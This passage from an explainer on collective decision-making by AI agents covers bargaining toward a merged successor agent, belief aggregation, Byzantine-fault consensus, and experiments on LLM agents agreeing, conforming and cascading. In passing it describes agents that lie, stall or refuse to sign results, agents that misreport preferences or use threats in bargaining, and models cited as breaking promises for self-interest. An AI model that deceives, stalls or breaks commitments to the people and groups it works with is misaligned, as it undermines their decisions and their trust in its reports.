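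Without payments, a successor that maximises a weighted sum needs more than the right weights. The weights that fit Nash's solution are 5 for A and 8 for B, which give X and Y a total of 58 each. The successor would be indifferent between X, Y and every lottery over them, so A and B would also have to tell it to use the probability 0.475. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this kind of tie among the open problems in designing a jointly owned AI, because some of the tied outcomes may leave a party worse off than if it had refused the deal.

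Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change Nash's solution, but copying the agent can. If B adds a copy of itself as a third party, B's gain counts twice in the product, and the probability of X falls from 0.475 to 0.23. In the equal-weight sum, adding one copy of B has the same effect as doubling B's utilities, so Y wins.

The solution also requires the parties to know the disagreement point and each other's full preferences, and Nash assumes that they are equally skilled at bargaining. If A could get 4 on its own after failed talks, it would gain less from a deal, and the solution would raise the probability of X to 0.725 to compensate. As Critch points out, A therefore has a reason to exaggerate what it could get on its own.

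Threats can also change the disagreement point. Nash's original model rules them out by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cover them. Suppose A credibly threatens to delete some shared files if there is no deal, which would leave A with a utility of −1 and B with −4. With this new disagreement point, the probability of X rises to about 0.81, and A's expected utility rises from 5.8 to 8.5 without A having to carry out the threat.

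Different bargaining rules respond differently to threats. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, start from different conditions than Nash and derive a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Without the threat, their rule picks X with probability 0.49, almost the same as Nash's. With the threat, it picks X with probability 0.59, so B would much prefer their rule to Nash's. If A and B haven't settled on a rule before the threat, they will probably disagree about the rule too.

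With more than two parties, some could threaten to leave and make a deal among themselves. For example, the five agents that rank Rust last in the first profile could threaten to write the program in Go without the other four. Ray and Vohra's (2024) solution for such cases still maximises the product of gains over the disagreement point, but only among deals that meet the limits set by what subgroups could get by leaving.

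### When the agents have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, but agents that work for different companies and have seen different data may disagree about this.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who are about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is

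0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1,

and both want to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4. A group that gives them equal weight would call off the duel, although both want it to go ahead. To favour the duel, the group would have to give one man more than five sixths of the weight.

The problem is worse when a group has to respect unanimous preferences between all possible gambles. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They prove that if the group respects unanimous beliefs and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone, one member must dictate its beliefs.

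Allowing agents to be unsure of the probabilities doesn't solve this. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies agents that consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. If each agent cares about something that doesn't affect the rest, the group has to ignore at least one of them unless they all share a most plausible distribution, so even a slight difference in what they find most plausible can force the group to ignore someone.

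A group can escape these results by overruling some unanimous preferences. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to following a unanimous preference when people hold it for conflicting reasons, as the two gentlemen do. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs, as Dai's 2008 post proposed for merged AIs.

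When a group averages its members' beliefs, its decision can depend on whether it does so before or after learning something new. In a version of the duel in Dietrich (2021), *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, the second man doesn't mind dying, and everyone learns that he doesn't have a better weapon after all. If the group averages the men's beliefs and then takes account of the news, it values the duel at 0.08 and allows it. If each man takes account of the news before the group averages their beliefs, it values the duel at −0.19 and calls it off. Someone who controls the timing of the news could therefore control the decision.

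Taking a *geometric* average of the members' probabilities, which multiplies them instead of adding them, makes the order irrelevant. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group can be fully rational only if it combines beliefs this way and takes a weighted sum of utilities. The group may still overrule its members when they agree for conflicting reasons.

### Betting on who is right

Critch instead keeps the requirement that no other policy would be better for everyone, with each party judging by its own beliefs. He shows that the successor agent must then give more weight over time to whichever party predicted better.

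In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give a cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot with fixed weights can't follow it, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them values the cake.

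Critch's general rule multiplies each party's initial weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If the cake is red, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27 and cutting it scores 20. When both parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the result to contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as robots.

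Small differences in prediction compound quickly. Suppose ten things happen, and one agent gave each of them a probability of 0.6 while the other gave 0.4. The ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the agents started with equal weights, their successor would then work almost entirely for the one that predicted better.

Different beliefs can therefore make a merger unstable whether or not the weights shift. Suppose A and B have agreed to choose X with probability 0.475, and then find that A thinks a test has a 60% chance of passing and B thinks 40%. If they instead chose X when the test passes and Y when it fails, A would expect 6.8 rather than 5.8 and B would expect 4.0 rather than 3.6, so both would want to reopen the agreement. But once the test has passed, B is left with X, which is worth only 1 to B, and would want to reopen the agreement again. An agreement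 with shifting weights lasts only if the losing party can't take back control.

It's also doubtful whether such bets are improvements. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, note that tastes can't be wrong, but if people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose counting a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could make everyone who takes part prefer it. The cake bet fails this test, because Alice prefers it only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Whatever the outcome, the bet is worth 30 to the two of them together, while cutting the cake is worth 40. Agents that expect to disagree about facts might do better to share their evidence before they bet, though Critch says his method doesn't yet handle trading information.

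### Disputes that come before the merger

A complete merger would prevent many later disputes. The successor has one utility function, so its preferences can't form a cycle. On the second profile, for instance, any set of weights would rank the three languages consistently, perhaps with ties. And if the original agents no longer exist, none of them can call another vote.

But the agents have to agree on much more beforehand than for a vote. They have to agree on the weights, or on a bargaining rule and a disagreement point that determine them, and on how to treat different beliefs. Each agent has a reason to misreport its preferences, beliefs and alternatives. They also have to decide who takes part, and copied agents are as much of a problem here as in a vote. If the bargaining fails, they have no successor and still have to choose a language.

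The agents must also verify the successor they have built. Dai's argument depends on their doing this once, but nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights. The agents could inspect the successor's training and instructions and test it on sample decisions, but it might behave differently on others. Whoever runs its hardware could also change it later, so one check at the start is enough only if the agents also control who can modify it.

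Agents that work for someone else may not be free to merge. Dai's later post notes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't allow this or allows it on different terms. If the Rust company can switch off its agents, it will probably want the same power over the merged agent, and so will the other two companies. Any of them could then end the arrangement when it dislikes a result.

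A vote is much less trouble when the only decision is which programming language to use. A joint agent makes more sense when the parties expect thousands of decisions, such as all the design choices in a large program, and can settle the weights in one contract. The three companies could set up such an agent without dissolving the original nine agents, but the nine would then have to accept its decisions, just as they would the result of a vote.

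## Getting every agent to record the same result

Suppose the nine agents vote on the first profile under ranked pairs, and Go wins. An agent that has counted the ballots correctly still has a reason to wait before writing any Go, because its code will be useless if the others are writing Rust. Each agent needs to know that the others have the same result.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) distinguishes several levels of knowledge within a group. At the first level, every agent knows that Go won. At the second, every agent also knows that every agent knows it, and so on. A fact that holds at every level is *common knowledge*. An organiser that tells each agent the result privately reaches only the first level. A public announcement reaches every level at once, as long as everyone knows that everyone heard it.

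No exchange of messages over an unreliable network can guarantee that every agent records the same result. In the standard illustration, from the computer scientist Jim Gray, two generals on separate hills will win only if both attack, but their messengers may be captured on the way. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough to make both attack, and take the shortest one that works. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, so it wasn't the shortest.

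The nine agents don't have to start at the same instant. Halpern and Moses show that agents can often attain weaker kinds of group knowledge, which are enough for them to act together eventually or within some time limit. They also note that the levels of group knowledge become equivalent if all the agents read from the same memory. A shared file comes close to shared memory, but whoever controls the file controls the result, and an agent may be acting on a copy it read an hour ago.

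### Safety, liveness and quorums

A consensus protocol is a set of message rules by which separate machines come to hold the same value without having to trust any one of them. It must provide both *safety*, which means that honest agents never settle on different values, and *liveness*, which means that each honest agent eventually settles on a value. A protocol could achieve safety alone by never recording anything, or liveness alone by having each agent immediately record its own favourite. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual third condition, *validity*, which requires that an honest participant proposed the value.

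"Honest" here means only that an agent follows the protocol. A Byzantine agent can deviate from it in any way, such as by telling one agent that Go won and another that TypeScript did.

Suppose ten agents keep the record and up to three may be Byzantine. Those three might never answer, so an honest agent records a result once seven agents have confirmed it. A group large enough to confirm a result is called a *quorum*. Any two groups of seven share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 members. At most three of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and an honest agent confirms only one result. Two different results therefore can't both get seven confirmations.

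The argument fails if three of the nine agents are Byzantine. An agent could then wait for no more than six confirmations. The three Byzantine agents could confirm Go to three of the honest agents and TypeScript to the other three, and both groups would count six confirmations.

In general, *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the classical theorem that, when every agent can reach every other and messages arrive on schedule, a protocol can guarantee agreement if and only if this condition holds. Digital signatures, which let an agent prove what another one told it, can relax the limit, but only if messages are sure to arrive by a known deadline. If agents may stop but never lie, a simple majority is enough for a quorum, since any two majorities share a member.

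Nine agents can therefore tolerate two Byzantine ones. That may be less protection than it seems, because related agents can fail together. If the company behind the four Rust agents tells them to cheat, the group has four Byzantine agents. Giving each of the three companies one machine would be worse, since three machines can't tolerate one that lies. To tolerate one, the companies would need a fourth machine under independent control.

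### Telling a slow agent from a dead one

Liveness also has a limit, even if nobody lies. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if a single participant may stop without warning and there is no limit on how slow the others may be. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives, but it assumes that participants have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell whether a silent participant has stopped or is only slow.

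To see why, call a situation *open* if either result is still possible, and suppose that a protocol always reaches a decision. Some sets of votes lead to Go and others to Rust, and changing one agent's vote at a time can turn a set of the first kind into one of the second. If no starting point were open, two sets that differ in only one agent's vote would therefore lead to different results. But if that agent is silent from the start, the others can't tell the two sets apart and must reach the same result in both. So at least one starting point is open.

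The rest of the proof shows that the result can stay open forever. Whichever message is due next, some order of delivery includes it and still leaves the result open. Otherwise, the result would at some point depend on a single step by one agent. If that agent stopped at that moment, the others would have to decide without knowing what it had done.

Such a run of unlucky delays is unlikely to last, and practical protocols take advantage of this by assuming *partial synchrony* (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026), which means that from some unknown moment on, messages arrive within a bounded time. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft stay safe however long the delays last, and they make progress once messages arrive on time. Alternatively, participants can flip coins, which can make the probability that they eventually decide equal to 1.

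Language models make the problem of slow agents worse. Ruan and colleagues timed three models on competition mathematics. The slowest averaged 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest 5.8. On easier problems, different models were slowest in different rounds. With a one-minute limit on answers, a group would often have mistaken a working agent for a failed one.

Leaving out slow agents can change the result of a vote. If the two Go agents miss the deadline on the first profile, Rust beats both other languages 4–3, although five of the nine agents rank it last. The deadline should therefore be generous, and the group could treat a result as final only if the missing ballots couldn't have changed it.

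The group also needs a rule for agents that vote and then stop. Wood, Mendes and Pulaj, in *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework*, study a condition that sounds harmless: if every agent that keeps running prefers one option to another, the recorded rankings must agree. Suppose up to three of the nine may stop, and their rankings form an even cycle:

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
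|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
| 3 | Go | TypeScript | Rust |
| 3 | TypeScript | Rust | Go |

Only the three agents in the second row prefer Go to Rust. An agent in the top row can't rule out that those three are about to stop, which would leave only agents that prefer Rust to Go, so it has to record Rust above Go. It also has to record Go above TypeScript, because only the three agents in the bottom row disagree, and they might be the ones about to stop. It therefore records its own ranking. Every other agent does the same, so the group ends up with three different records. Wood and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no protocol can even keep the number of different rankings down to two.

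The solution is to drop the condition and also count the ballots of agents that have since stopped. The agents should first agree on which ballots have arrived and then count exactly those.

### Can agents simply talk until they agree?

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a simple game to test whether language-model agents can reach a common result by talking to each other, without a special protocol. Each agent received a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of the numbers received. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as valid agreement if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

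No agent had a stake in which number won, and an ordinary program could solve the problem in one exchange by having every agent announce its number and adopt the lowest. Yet in 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, the groups reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Of the two small open models used, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of runs and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%. Across both models, success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

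Mentioning possible adversaries lowered the larger model's success rate even though none were present. The rate was 59.1% when the instructions said that Byzantine agents might be present and 75.4% when they didn't. Without the warning, the groups also took about half as long to agree.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. The Byzantine agents could lie, but they couldn't send different messages to different agents, impersonate another agent or block messages. Even one made the success rate collapse. The groups rarely settled on a wrong result and mostly ran out of time, so the failures were of liveness rather than safety. But the stopping rule made stalling easy. With four Byzantine agents out of 12, the game could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop, unless a Byzantine agent also voted to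 stop.

These are small models, and stronger ones do better at similar tasks. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, July 2025) tested agents on a set of coordination problems, including one in which they had to agree on 0 or 1 by exchanging messages only with their neighbours in a network. In groups of 4 to 16 agents, none of them Byzantine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, 67% of the time. In a separate test of larger networks, the performance of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker Google model, fell to almost zero with 100 agents. All of these models are now far behind the leading ones, which would probably find the number game easy. It is harder to guess whether the leading models could also resist a capable adversary, since the adversary could run on one too.

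Irrelevant information can also disrupt more recent models. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models and had them choose a leader or agree on whom to exclude. No agent gained anything from the choice. When the agents could see which family each one belonged to, they split into factions by family. The success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and the groups needed 30% more rounds on average. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced the family names with colours, so the agents didn't split because similar models think alike.

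### Dropping the highest and lowest values

One response is to keep the conversation but control what each agent hears. Anand and Pappas ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of Byzantine ones, all using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. By the 3*B* + 1 rule, a working protocol exists for up to seven Byzantine agents, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. The talking agents often failed to reach agreement even when there were far fewer. In one experiment with ten runs per setting, they agreed 70% of the time with no Byzantine agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. Allowing more rounds didn't reliably help.

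This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some protocol works, not that any reasonable-looking behaviour will. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical protocols that removes the *B* lowest and *B* highest of the others' numbers before an agent sees them. Agreement rose to about 100%.

For example, suppose seven honest agents hold 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and three Byzantine agents send 0, 0 and 50. In order, the ten numbers are

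0, 0, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25, 27, 50.

The filter drops three from each end and leaves 20, 21, 22 and 23. If the agent adopts their average, it moves to 21.5.

A surviving number can't be lower than every honest number. If it were, the three numbers dropped from the low end would be too, which would take four Byzantine agents, and there are only three. The same argument applies at the high end. The Byzantine agents can still influence the result by sending different numbers to different agents. An agent that receives 0 from all three keeps 18, 20, 21 and 22, and moves to their average, 20.25. One that receives 50 from all three keeps 22, 23, 25 and 27, and moves to 24.25. These are the extremes, so one round reduces the spread among honest agents from 9 to at most 4, and further rounds bring them closer.

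In the experiment, the filter only removed numbers, and the model still chose its own next proposal. The filter also worked when the researchers set it to remove six numbers from each end, even though only zero, two or four agents were Byzantine. This is useful because a group rarely knows exactly how many of its agents are Byzantine. But the Byzantine agents were not told about the filter, and they had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

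The filter is also unsuitable for ballots. Options such as Rust, Go and TypeScript have no highest or lowest value, and even when options are numbers, an unusual preference isn't a sign of dishonesty. In the earlier testing-budget vote, for example, the filter would discard the votes for 10% and 70%, even if both agents were honest. It is better suited to estimates of a fact, such as how long a test will take, where honest agents should give similar answers.

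### When agents can check the answer

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It tested groups of seven language-model agents on arithmetic questions. Even with six "malicious" members, the final majority answer was correct 70–90% of the time, depending on which agents could talk to each other. Groups of conventional agents, which gave preset answers, failed when more than two or three members were malicious.

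However, the six malicious agents were weaker models that often answered correctly. Before any discussion, 63–71% of all seven agents' answers were correct. If the six had always been wrong, the figure could have been at most one in seven, or 14%. The researchers also used only ten questions of each type, picked to separate strong models from weak ones. Most importantly, an agent can do the arithmetic itself and ignore the others, but it can't do that when the question is how the others voted.

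Zheng and colleagues also proposed giving more weight to confident agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, showed that Byzantine agents can defeat this simply by claiming complete confidence. In their own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to a fixed number of those it rates below its own. They tested both methods on competition mathematics with three Byzantine agents and four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than those in the number games. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems with the new method and 10.0% with confidence weighting. But the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so they would have done better still by keeping their original answers.

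*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes another filter, in which several agents score each answer and the group combines the scores in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. The filter works as long as most of the scoring agents are honest.

All three methods work only if agents can recognise a good answer. The nine agents have no test for whether a choice of language is good. An agent that favoured Rust and scored the others' ballots on merit would discard the ones it disagreed with.

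### Leaving the record to a fixed protocol

The agents can discuss the languages as much as they like before the vote, but they shouldn't rely on discussion to establish what the vote decided. Conventional software can do that:

1. Each agent submits one signed ballot that ranks the options on a fixed list. The ballot stays sealed until the deadline, and the agent can't change it.
2. A consensus protocol settles which ballots arrived in time.
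3. An ordinary program on each machine opens those ballots and applies the rule that the agents chose beforehand, including the tie-break.
4. Each machine signs the result, and the agents record it once seven of the nine signatures match. An agent that was offline can check the signatures later instead of asking around.

Making each ballot final matters because language models change their answers. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents whose answers to a problem are 17, 17 and 13. After they compare their reasoning, the answers become 13, 17 and 13, so a system that stopped after the first round would have recorded 17 and one that stopped after the second would have recorded 13. In one of their tests, a small Llama model changed its answer to 64 of 100 questions after seeing other agents' answers, while the stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed only one. But even strong models vary without discussion.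 *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put 756 game scenarios to GPT-5 five times each, and it chose the same action all five times in only 61.4% of them.

Ruan and colleagues propose a protocol for such agents that waits until enough of them have agreed for several rounds. It lets the group replace an answer with a better one later, so it suits problems where some answers are better than others but not a binding vote, which needs one final result.

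Separate copies of a record can quickly become inconsistent. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026), agents sent each other full descriptions of their tasks instead of pointing to a shared file, and within minutes the copies no longer matched. One agent took part in an experiment through one channel while its session on another channel had no information about it. The researchers solved this with a shared record in Git, a system that tracks every version of a file, who changed it and where changes conflict.

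Messages between agents can also gradually change in meaning, even when no single step contains an obvious error, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A consensus protocol ensures that all agents hold the same text, but they may still interpret it differently. A specific decision such as "Use Go, version 1.25" is therefore better to record than a paragraph summarising the group's views.

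### Agents that care about the result

In the number games, the honest agents often failed to agree even though they had no preference about the outcome. In a real vote, the losers may prefer no result to the one they got. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports in its subtitle that leading models "easily break public promises for self-interest", so a losing agent may break a promise to confirm the result.

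With a fixed protocol, agents don't have to agree on a number by talking, but enough of them still have to take part. On the first profile, Go beats Rust only 5–4. If the four Rust agents control their own machines and refuse to sign, the result gets only five of the seven signatures it needs, and the group has no record. Each refusal looks the same as a crash, so the other agents may not be able to tell that it was deliberate.

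Lowering the quorum to five would prevent this but make the record unsafe. Two groups of five among nine agents may have only one member in common, and if that agent is Byzantine, it can sign both results. The group could instead have outside machines keep the record, so that it wouldn't need the losers' signatures. But it would then have to trust whoever runs those machines, and the Rust agents could still refuse to write Go.

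## Judging agreement that arises by imitation

The nine agents might settle on a language without a vote. Suppose they announce their choices one at a time in a shared channel. Each names its own favourite unless some language already leads both others by at least two, in which case it joins the leader. On the first profile, if two Rust agents speak first, everyone after them joins and Rust wins 9–0. With the same rankings, Go wins 9–0 if the two Go agents speak first.

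This is a *cascade*. Once an option has a lead, later agents copy it, and their own opinions stop affecting the result. Someone who read only the nine messages would see unanimous support for Rust, although five of the nine agents rank it last.

### Following the majority

Groups of language-model agents can reach agreement in much this way when nobody has told them to agree. The best-known experiment is in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, August 2026). The researchers split a group evenly between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing.

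Let *m* be the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The preprint, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), gives the probability that an agent picks the first option as

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the *majority force*, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is zero, the agent in effect flips a coin. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

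Suppose the first option leads 60–40, so *m* = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks it about 60% of the time, which leaves the split roughly unchanged. The figure is 55% with β = 0.5, so the lead tends to shrink, and 69% with β = 2, so the lead tends to grow. A lasting majority can therefore form only if β is above 1.

Full agreement takes more than that. Even when everyone else supports one option, an agent picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment, which is fewer than one when β is greater than (ln *N*)/2. This threshold is about 1.1 for nine agents, 2 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. With β = 2, a group of 50 typically has one dissenter and will soon have none. A group of 1,000 has about 20 and would take impractically long to reach a moment when all of them conform.

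In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain group size. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* puts this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

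These models are all at least two years old, and the limit rose quickly with capability, so today's models might reach agreement in even larger groups. But the agents saw only a list of choices, and conversation can work differently. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), groups of six agents debated in ordinary sentences and rated their opinions from 0 to 100. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 ended with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed 59 to 76 points apart. A simpler test would have wrongly predicted which models would converge. When an agent saw only one other agent's opinion as a number, the DeepSeek model moved towards it the most and Claude the least.

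### How group size can change the result

Agents can also reach a common choice without seeing the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with the *naming game* in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and its instructions contain nothing about the wider group.

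To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers first measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They used 11 pairs of words with known social associations. Nearly all the groups settled on one word, but the members' initial preferences were often a poor predictor of which word it would be.

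Sometimes the interaction amplified a slight preference in each agent into a strong one in the group. It could also create a preference, as it did with GPT-4o agents, which initially had none between "White" and "African". They settled on "African" 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and every time in groups of 1,000. In other cases the interaction reversed a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

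The first few meetings matter a lot in a small group, because a couple of lucky matches can fill everyone's memory with one word. In a large group, luck averages out, and the result depends on small regularities in how the model responds to its memories. Testing a single agent with an empty memory can't detect these regularities. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical preferences.

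Larger groups found it harder to agree in De Marzo's experiment, but in the naming game they agreed more predictably, probably because each agent had to match only one partner at a time. The naming game is still very different from a real choice between programming languages. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers chose words likely to reveal biases. When they let agents give short reasons for their choices, interaction still created preferences that grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that setting.

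If the effect carries over, whoever sets the size of a group has some control over what it agrees on. An operator could switch a Llama group's preference from one word to the other by adding a sixth agent, without telling any agent what to choose.

### Groups that get stuck

The letters k and z gave agents no reason to prefer either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with options that models do have opinions about. They used nine models and 100 pairs of options, from "cats" and "dogs" to opposing views on immigration. The formula needed one more number, *h*, for the agent's bias towards the first option:

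P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Suppose a large group is choosing between Go and Rust, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards Go. When the others are evenly split, an agent picks Go 69% of the time. When they all support Rust, it picks Go only 4% of the time. A group that starts out on Rust therefore stays there, with about 94% of its members supporting Rust at any moment.

With a bias of 0.3, the group escapes. Enough agents switch to Go to make the next switch more likely, and eventually most of them support Go. The largest bias that a group can override in this way is

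√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This comes to 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3, so the more strongly agents conform, the stronger the preference their group can override.

Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B behaved as the formula predicts. From an even split, they always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups settled on each option, and when 45 did, nearly all groups kept it. But groups running on the same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. The researchers estimate that a group could get stuck on the option its members disfavour for over 60% of the option pairs with this Gemma model, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

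A group's agreement can persist after its original cause is removed. The researchers added 35 "stubborn" agents that always supported the second option to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched to that option and didn't switch back after the stubborn agents left. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. The remaining agents didn't remember the stubborn ones, but each still saw a list of others who supported the second option. In the energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

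Thirty-five outsiders is a lot for a group of 50, though the researchers write that fewer than 10% was sometimes enough. The bias *h* comes from how agents behave in groups, so it may differ from what an agent would say alone. The two commercial models also ran with little or no reasoning. An agent that reasoned about why everyone supported Rust might be harder to sway.

### When there is a right answer

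Imitation can help a group if the agents that are right have more influence than those that are wrong. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each message gave a position and one reason for it, and each agent saw some of the others as friendly and some as unfriendly. The agents usually began with weak opinions, which grew stronger as they talked. Some communities reached consensus, and others split into opposing camps.

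With all four of the main models, majorities on mathematics questions with two possible answers switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The researchers fitted a formula much like De Marzo's to the data and found that agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong answer did. On political statements, which had no correct answer, the same process produced an unintended drift, with majorities moving from left to right more often than from right to left.

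A majority arguing for a wrong answer can also mislead an agent that would have been right alone. In Ko, Shin and colleagues' *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent answered a question after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such opponents, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. With all five against it, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments for the wrong answer reduced accuracy more than short ones.

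A vote doesn't solve this if the agents have already conformed to one another's views. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on *hidden-profile* tasks, such as choosing between two job candidates or two investments. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these were decisive for the right one. The agents talked and then voted.

Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the questions weren't too hard. For a group to succeed, an agent had to realise that its own information mattered, and the others had to take that information seriously instead of sticking to the apparent consensus. The votes were real and gave clear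 results, but they mostly recorded a consensus that had formed before the decisive facts had any effect.

### Would this count as a decision?

Agreement by imitation is often unambiguous. When all 50 agents support k, any agent that looks at the list can see the outcome. However, nothing marks when the question is settled. In the experiments, the researchers decided that. Flint and colleagues, for example, counted a group as agreed once 98% of its recent meetings were matches. The agents had no such rule, and none of them could have known that the group had agreed.

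Agreement that arises by imitation can also resist small disturbances. A large group that has converged can often take in a few dissenters without changing its choice, whereas two more Rust agents would overturn Go's 5–4 win over Rust on the first profile. But if the group started afresh, the result might well be reversed. If the Gemma agents that got stuck had cast sealed ballots instead, most would presumably have picked the option they favour when the group is evenly split.

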